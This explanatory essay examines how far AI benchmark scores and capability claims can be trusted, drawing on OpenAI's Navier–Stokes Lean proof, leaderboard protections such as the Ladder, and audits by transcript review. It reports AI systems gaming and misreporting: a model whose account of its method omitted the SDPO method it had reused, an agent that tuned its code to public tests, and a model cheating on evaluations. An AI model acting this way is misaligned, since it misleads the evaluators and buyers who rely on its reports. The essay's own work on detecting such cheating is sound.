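Newer models did better, but they had an unfair advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had apparently memorised in training. Its account of the method never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. In another experiment, Fable 5 was given the full text of the paper and still did not match the original score.

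The test covers only one research problem, and Owen and Bye say that models are improving exceptionally fast, so it is better evidence for the need to check AI-written research than for a lasting limit on what AI can discover. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify. Mathematics can be such a task if someone writes the proof in a form a computer can check.

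### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some 10,000 agents worked together for about 88 hours and found that it could.

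For part of that day, the claim was unverified, as Shumer's first post about Reflection had been. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, objected that OpenAI had described the result to reporters on a call without releasing anything to check. Meanwhile, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had published machine-checkable proofs of related results. OpenAI then released its own proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

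A Lean proof has to spell out every definition and step, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The main theorem in OpenAI's public code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is roughly that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A second theorem is much the same but covers flows that repeat in space. These are options C and D in the Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, and proving either would settle it.

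Anyone with a suitable computer can download the code and run the check with two commands. There are also instructions for a separate checking tool called Comparator. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to write the Lean version, which took another 17 hours. Readers don't have to trust Astra, because Lean would have rejected the proof if Astra had failed to justify a difficult step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

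People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it supports the headline. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and is pushed by an outside force, so the theorem doesn't show that a fluid can break down without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize, but only through a controversial loophole in the rules. OpenAI said it would not claim the money, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took that as a sign that the company doubted whether the proof met the prize's criteria. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI said outright that the proof resolved the problem, and it may have had other reasons to decline the prize, such as the dispute over credit.

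Lean can't settle that dispute either. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's training data to investigate that, and the published code contains none of it.

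### What outsiders could test

The failed claims differ from the proof mainly in how much of the claim outsiders could test with what they had.

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | What they still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B beats GPT-4o | The downloadable model | Which model had produced the original scores |
| Kernels 10 to 100 times as fast | The programs themselves | Very little |
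| GPT-5 solved ten open problems | The papers it had found | Very little |
| Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 | Each hospital's own summaries | The rate, without an enormous sample |
| 98% accuracy at spotting AI text | The tool's verdicts on any text | How the company had arrived at 98% |
| A smooth fluid flow can break down | The complete proof | Where the ideas came from |

Reflection's weights, Sakana's kernels and the papers GPT-5 found were all public, and all three claims failed within days because people checked them. The claims about Pieces and Workado needed official investigations. Workado's customers could have run the tool on texts whose authors they knew, so access alone isn't enough to get a claim tested. A claim about a famous model or problem also attracts more volunteer testers than one about a text detector.

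The quality of the check matters too. Sakana wrote its own test, and its search had thousands of chances to find a gap in that test. OpenAI used Lean's checker, which came from outside the company and which mathematicians had used on many other proofs. OpenAI ran the check before it announced the result, whereas Weil posted about the Erdős problems before anyone had asked Bloom what "open" meant.

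Some claims, such as an error rate, can't come with a complete check, however honest the company is, because they depend on every attempt, including the discarded ones. A proof has to succeed only once, so OpenAI could run thousands of agents and publish the one argument that passed, and the theorem would still be true. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem and several others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked most promising. The proof therefore shows that the system can solve a very hard problem, but not how likely it is to solve the next one. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' records needs evidence of how often the software gets them right.

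## What makes a score more trustworthy

Despite these faults, benchmarks have usually been a good guide to which of two models is better. They have been a poorer guide to how often a model will succeed at a particular job, which is what a hospital or other buyer needs to know. Test-makers can make scores more reliable in several ways, and outsiders can check the scores, but each safeguard fixes some faults and misses others.

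### The case for benchmarks

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, but he also makes a strong argument for them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual complaints, including that developers tune their models to popular tests and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. But he argues that anyone who thinks AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have worked in some sense, because the field has advanced mainly by competing on them.

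Benchmarks worked even though researchers ignored the statistical rule that test sets should be locked away so that nobody can tune a model to them. Researchers put the test sets online and competed on them for years. Hardt finds that the rankings held up across datasets but the scores did not. Models come out in much the same order on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest, as on CIFAR-10, which uses tiny pictures in only ten categories. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy, by contrast, changes even between similar datasets.

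*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly built ImageNet test sets. In one comparison, a model was counted as correct on a picture if the right label was among its five best guesses. The top 11 models each scored 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower than on the original test. The only changes in their ranking were four swaps between neighbours that had originally scored within 0.1 points of each other.

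Changing a benchmark's questions tends to move every model's score in the same direction, so the rankings change little. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, all the scores rose but the order stayed much the same.

### Whether language models keep their order

Hardt thinks this defence is weaker for language models. They train on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen far more material like the test than another. Many leaderboards also combine results from several tasks, and a model with no chance of winning can then change the order of the others. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's place on two tasks. Model A beats Model B on one task and loses on the other, so they tie. Then a weak Model C is added, and it places between them on the task A won and last on the other. B's average place worsens from 1.5 to 2 and A takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

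Newer studies suggest that language models keep their order when the kind of task stays the same. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) found a consistent ranking across three separate samples of 1,000 questions and larger samples of 2,000 and 4,000. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of 10,000 random resamplings of the problems. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gave 15 models three versions of a prompt for summarising legal texts. Judging by the agreement it reports, two versions put about 84% of the pairs of models in the same order. The best and worst groups stayed apart, and most of the movement was among models in the middle with similar scores, which is another reason to report tiers instead of exact ranks.

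Rankings are much less stable when the task changes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on tests of common sense and on other tasks, and found that a model typically moved by six or seven places. The top three models were also mostly different. Some of the models date from 2022 and 2023, so current ones may behave differently. Still, a buyer should be wary of choosing a model for one job because it leads at another.

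Unequal preparation causes some of these shifts. Hardt recommends giving every model the same practice before the test, so that none has an advantage from having seen similar questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this with a short round of reinforcement learning. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, were quite different before the practice and much more alike after it. Rewording the questions can have a similar effect. In *Position* (2025), two small models beat larger ones from the same families on one test, but the larger models moved ahead after the researchers reworded the questions.

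Giving models equal practice is a good way to compare what they could learn to do, but it requires access to their internal parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Customers also buy models without the extra practice, so the adjusted ranking may not reflect how well those models perform for them.

### What a stable ranking leaves out

Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. A ranking may be enough for a researcher deciding which design to build on, but a business deciding whether to let a model work alone also needs to know how often it fails.

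Suppose two models score 96% and 90% on a benchmark, but 66% and 60% on a company's own work. The ranking is the same, so the company was right to choose the leader. But if it stopped checking the work because it expected four errors in every 100 tasks, it will get 34. The company also couldn't tell from the ranking that neither model was good enough, or whether the same tasks would fail every time. It needs a measure such as pass^k to assess that consistency.

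Rankings can be useful to science even when the scores behind them are too high. But test-makers have to fix the scores to make them useful to buyers. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt's view in a new book is that benchmarks are broken "but not unfixable".

### Private tests and the Ladder

A private test can show that a high public score came from tuning. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes having an AI agent spend a month building a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. On a large public set of speed tests, the agent's program became 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival. On a set the agent had not used, it was ten times slower on the searches that finished in a reasonable time, and Luu gave up waiting for some others. Luu had told the agent not to tune to the public tests, but had not supervised it. Warning the agent that a hidden test would later judge its work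 helped moderately. This is only one project, but the public result alone would have badly misled a buyer.

Keeping the questions private is not enough if competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows none of the answers can do the following:

1. Submit 100 sets of random answers and note the scores.
2. Reverse all the answers in each set that scored below 50%.
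3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the sets now give.

The final set will score about 60%, because every score revealed a little about the hidden answers. On new questions, the same person would get 50%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away much less. The organiser sets a margin, such as one percentage point. If a new submission beats the competitor's published best by more than the margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old one:

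| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score the competitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 72% |

The competitor can't tell that the second submission did slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse, so they can't exploit these small differences. With a margin of one point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the competitor makes.

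Blum and Hardt prove that when a competitor submits k times to a test of n questions, the Ladder's largest likely error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter. In an experiment with a deliberate attack, scores quickly became inaccurate on the usual system of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, while the Ladder's error stayed small. The researchers also replayed real submissions from a Kaggle contest in which competitors had done little tuning to the test. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking, so the protection did little harm when it wasn't needed.

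The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a competitor with ten accounts would need a test ten times as large. Blum and Hardt's stricter version doesn't need this assumption. It runs a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking, so a new leader has to beat the old one by the margin.

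Requiring a minimum margin for new records means that small but real improvements go unpublished. A one-point margin would have held back many of the records set on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Readers would benefit because luck could explain gains that small, but developers would have fewer records to announce.

The Ladder does nothing about faulty questions or cheating. Test questions are also hard to keep private from the developer of a commercial model, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers. A developer that records them has a copy of the test. The evaluator can demand a promise not to store the questions or train on them, but usually can't check whether the developer has done either.

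### Fresh questions

Test-makers who can't keep their questions secret can replace them. Ganhotra cites research on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of programming problems, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and those least like it. Familiar problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. LiveCodeBench, a newer test, gives each problem's release date, so evaluators can use only problems released after a model's training ended.

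New questions can also show differences between models that an old test no longer picks up. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials science test that is now too easy, but they were 18.7 points apart on the newer *FrontierMat*.

Regularly replacing a test's questions makes scores from different months hard to compare. If the best score falls from 70% to 65% after an update, the new questions may simply be harder. The test-maker can check by running older models on the new questions, if developers still offer those models. Outsiders have also had less time to find mistakes in new questions, and an agent with web access may find recently posted answers. Regular replacement therefore works best on tests where a program can check the answers and the agent's internet access is restricted.

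### Screening for faulty questions

Having experts reread every question is slow, so two Stanford researchers, Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, use statistics to choose which ones to reread. Their method flags questions that unusually many models get wrong. An AI model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is flawed. According to Stanford HAI, 84% of the questions flagged across nine popular benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. On one question, the correct answer was "$5", but the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

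The 84% measures how often a flag is right, but not how many faulty questions the method misses. Because the method relies on models' failures, it will probably miss questions that every model passes because the answer leaked or the check was too weak. Cleaning a benchmark only this way would remove some of the faults that make scores too low, but could leave most of those that make scores too high.

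*FrontierMat* uses a related check that compares results on each problem with results on all the others. If weak models solve a problem that strong ones fail, its reference answer may be wrong. The researchers checked 177 problems, and on 73% of them, models that did better on the rest of the test also tended to do better on that problem. The other 27% are worth rechecking, although with only six models, a sound problem could easily fail the check by chance. The check can't assess a problem that every model fails, because the results don't differ between models. All five general-purpose models failed 129 problems (39% of the full set), and these will matter most as models improve.

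Benchmarks also need someone to repair them. Koyejo said benchmark organisations had a "mixed" reaction to the Stanford work. Most agreed they needed more reliable measurements, but they were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

### Reading the record of each run

Even a sound question gives a misleading result if the model cheats. The best evidence of cheating is the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a search tool and used it to produce its cheating figures. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI models review each transcript. The reviewers receive a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, the original score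 and the intended solution. Each one reports any cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted only cases where the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5.

AI reviewers that read the whole transcript can catch problems that a grader would miss if it saw only the final answer. Lowering the cut-off for their average score catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms for people to check. Averaging can also hide a disagreement. If one reviewer gives a case 9 and the other two give it 2, the average is 4.3 and the case doesn't count, even if the first reviewer was right. AI reviewers have missed many rule violations in other tests too, so evaluators should still have people read a random sample of the transcripts, including those that no reviewer flagged.

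Outsiders can search for cheating only if they have the transcripts. If a company publishes only a percentage, readers have to rely on the company's own search, which it may not have done.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra's answer is a simple rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
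- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit
- what the test-makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team around the model. If the audit trail showed that the model had scored only 50% on the cleaner tasks, the director might still buy it, but would probably keep more people to check its work. A trail with a verdict on each task would also let readers recalculate every rival's score without the faulty tasks. OpenAI's two audits of programming benchmarks did not allow this.

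The rule works best for public benchmarks, because publishing a private benchmark's tasks and verdicts would reveal the test. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, but there the company would be writing the audit trail for scores it uses to advertise. It could describe every task honestly and still leave out nine worse runs. A useful audit trail therefore also needs to list the runs and model versions the company discarded, and someone outside the company needs to check that list against the original records.

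### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators often get better access by accepting limits on what they may publish. The nonprofit METR described its arrangement with OpenAI in its report on GPT‑5.6 Sol, the model that cheated too much for a firm estimate of its ability. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to questions about risk. Ordinary customers would not get most of this, and the raw reasoning is especially useful for telling an honest solution from a shortcut.

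In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

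METR still reported Sol's cheating, so OpenAI evidently didn't use its approval to remove all the bad news. That is reassuring about this post, but less so about the whole system, because the public might never learn of a report that a company blocked. The published reports could then look better than the full set, just as the best of many test runs looks better than all the runs together.

METR's note on independence doesn't mention who paid for the work. Payment can matter even if the customer has no right to block anything, because an evaluator that depends on a few large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Neither fact shows that a result was wrong, but readers need to know about such payments to decide how much weight to give a score.

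An evaluator that uses only what the public can use, as Artificial Analysis did with the downloadable Reflection 70B, doesn't need a company's approval. Testing this way shows what customers get, and special access lets evaluators look for problems that customers can't see, so the two approaches are more useful together. Evaluators should state in each report who paid, what they could examine and who could have stopped publication.

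### The White House timetable for auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, promising to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that these "independent auditors" are to assess whether the companies' AI systems work as their designers intended.

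The timetable comes from a meeting on 3 December. Each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

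These dated commitments don't specifically cover capability claims, and none mentions benchmark scores or launch announcements. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that the auditors would "monitor model safety" and that the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The September wording is broader, and an auditor could reasonably argue that an agent that falsely reports finishing its work is not doing what its designers intended. But an auditor could also meet the new commitments without checking any advertised scores.

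Two people in the audit business want rules for auditors as well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both their firms could win work under stricter rules, but they have a point, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick an undemanding one.

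The choice of test could matter as much as the choice of auditor. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, using different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. One model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the combination, and two others moved across six. The models at the top and bottom were more stable, and Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest. These were mostly small, openly available models, so the results may not apply to the six companies' best systems. But if a company can choose the safety test after seeing the results, even an honest auditor could confirm a flattering rank.
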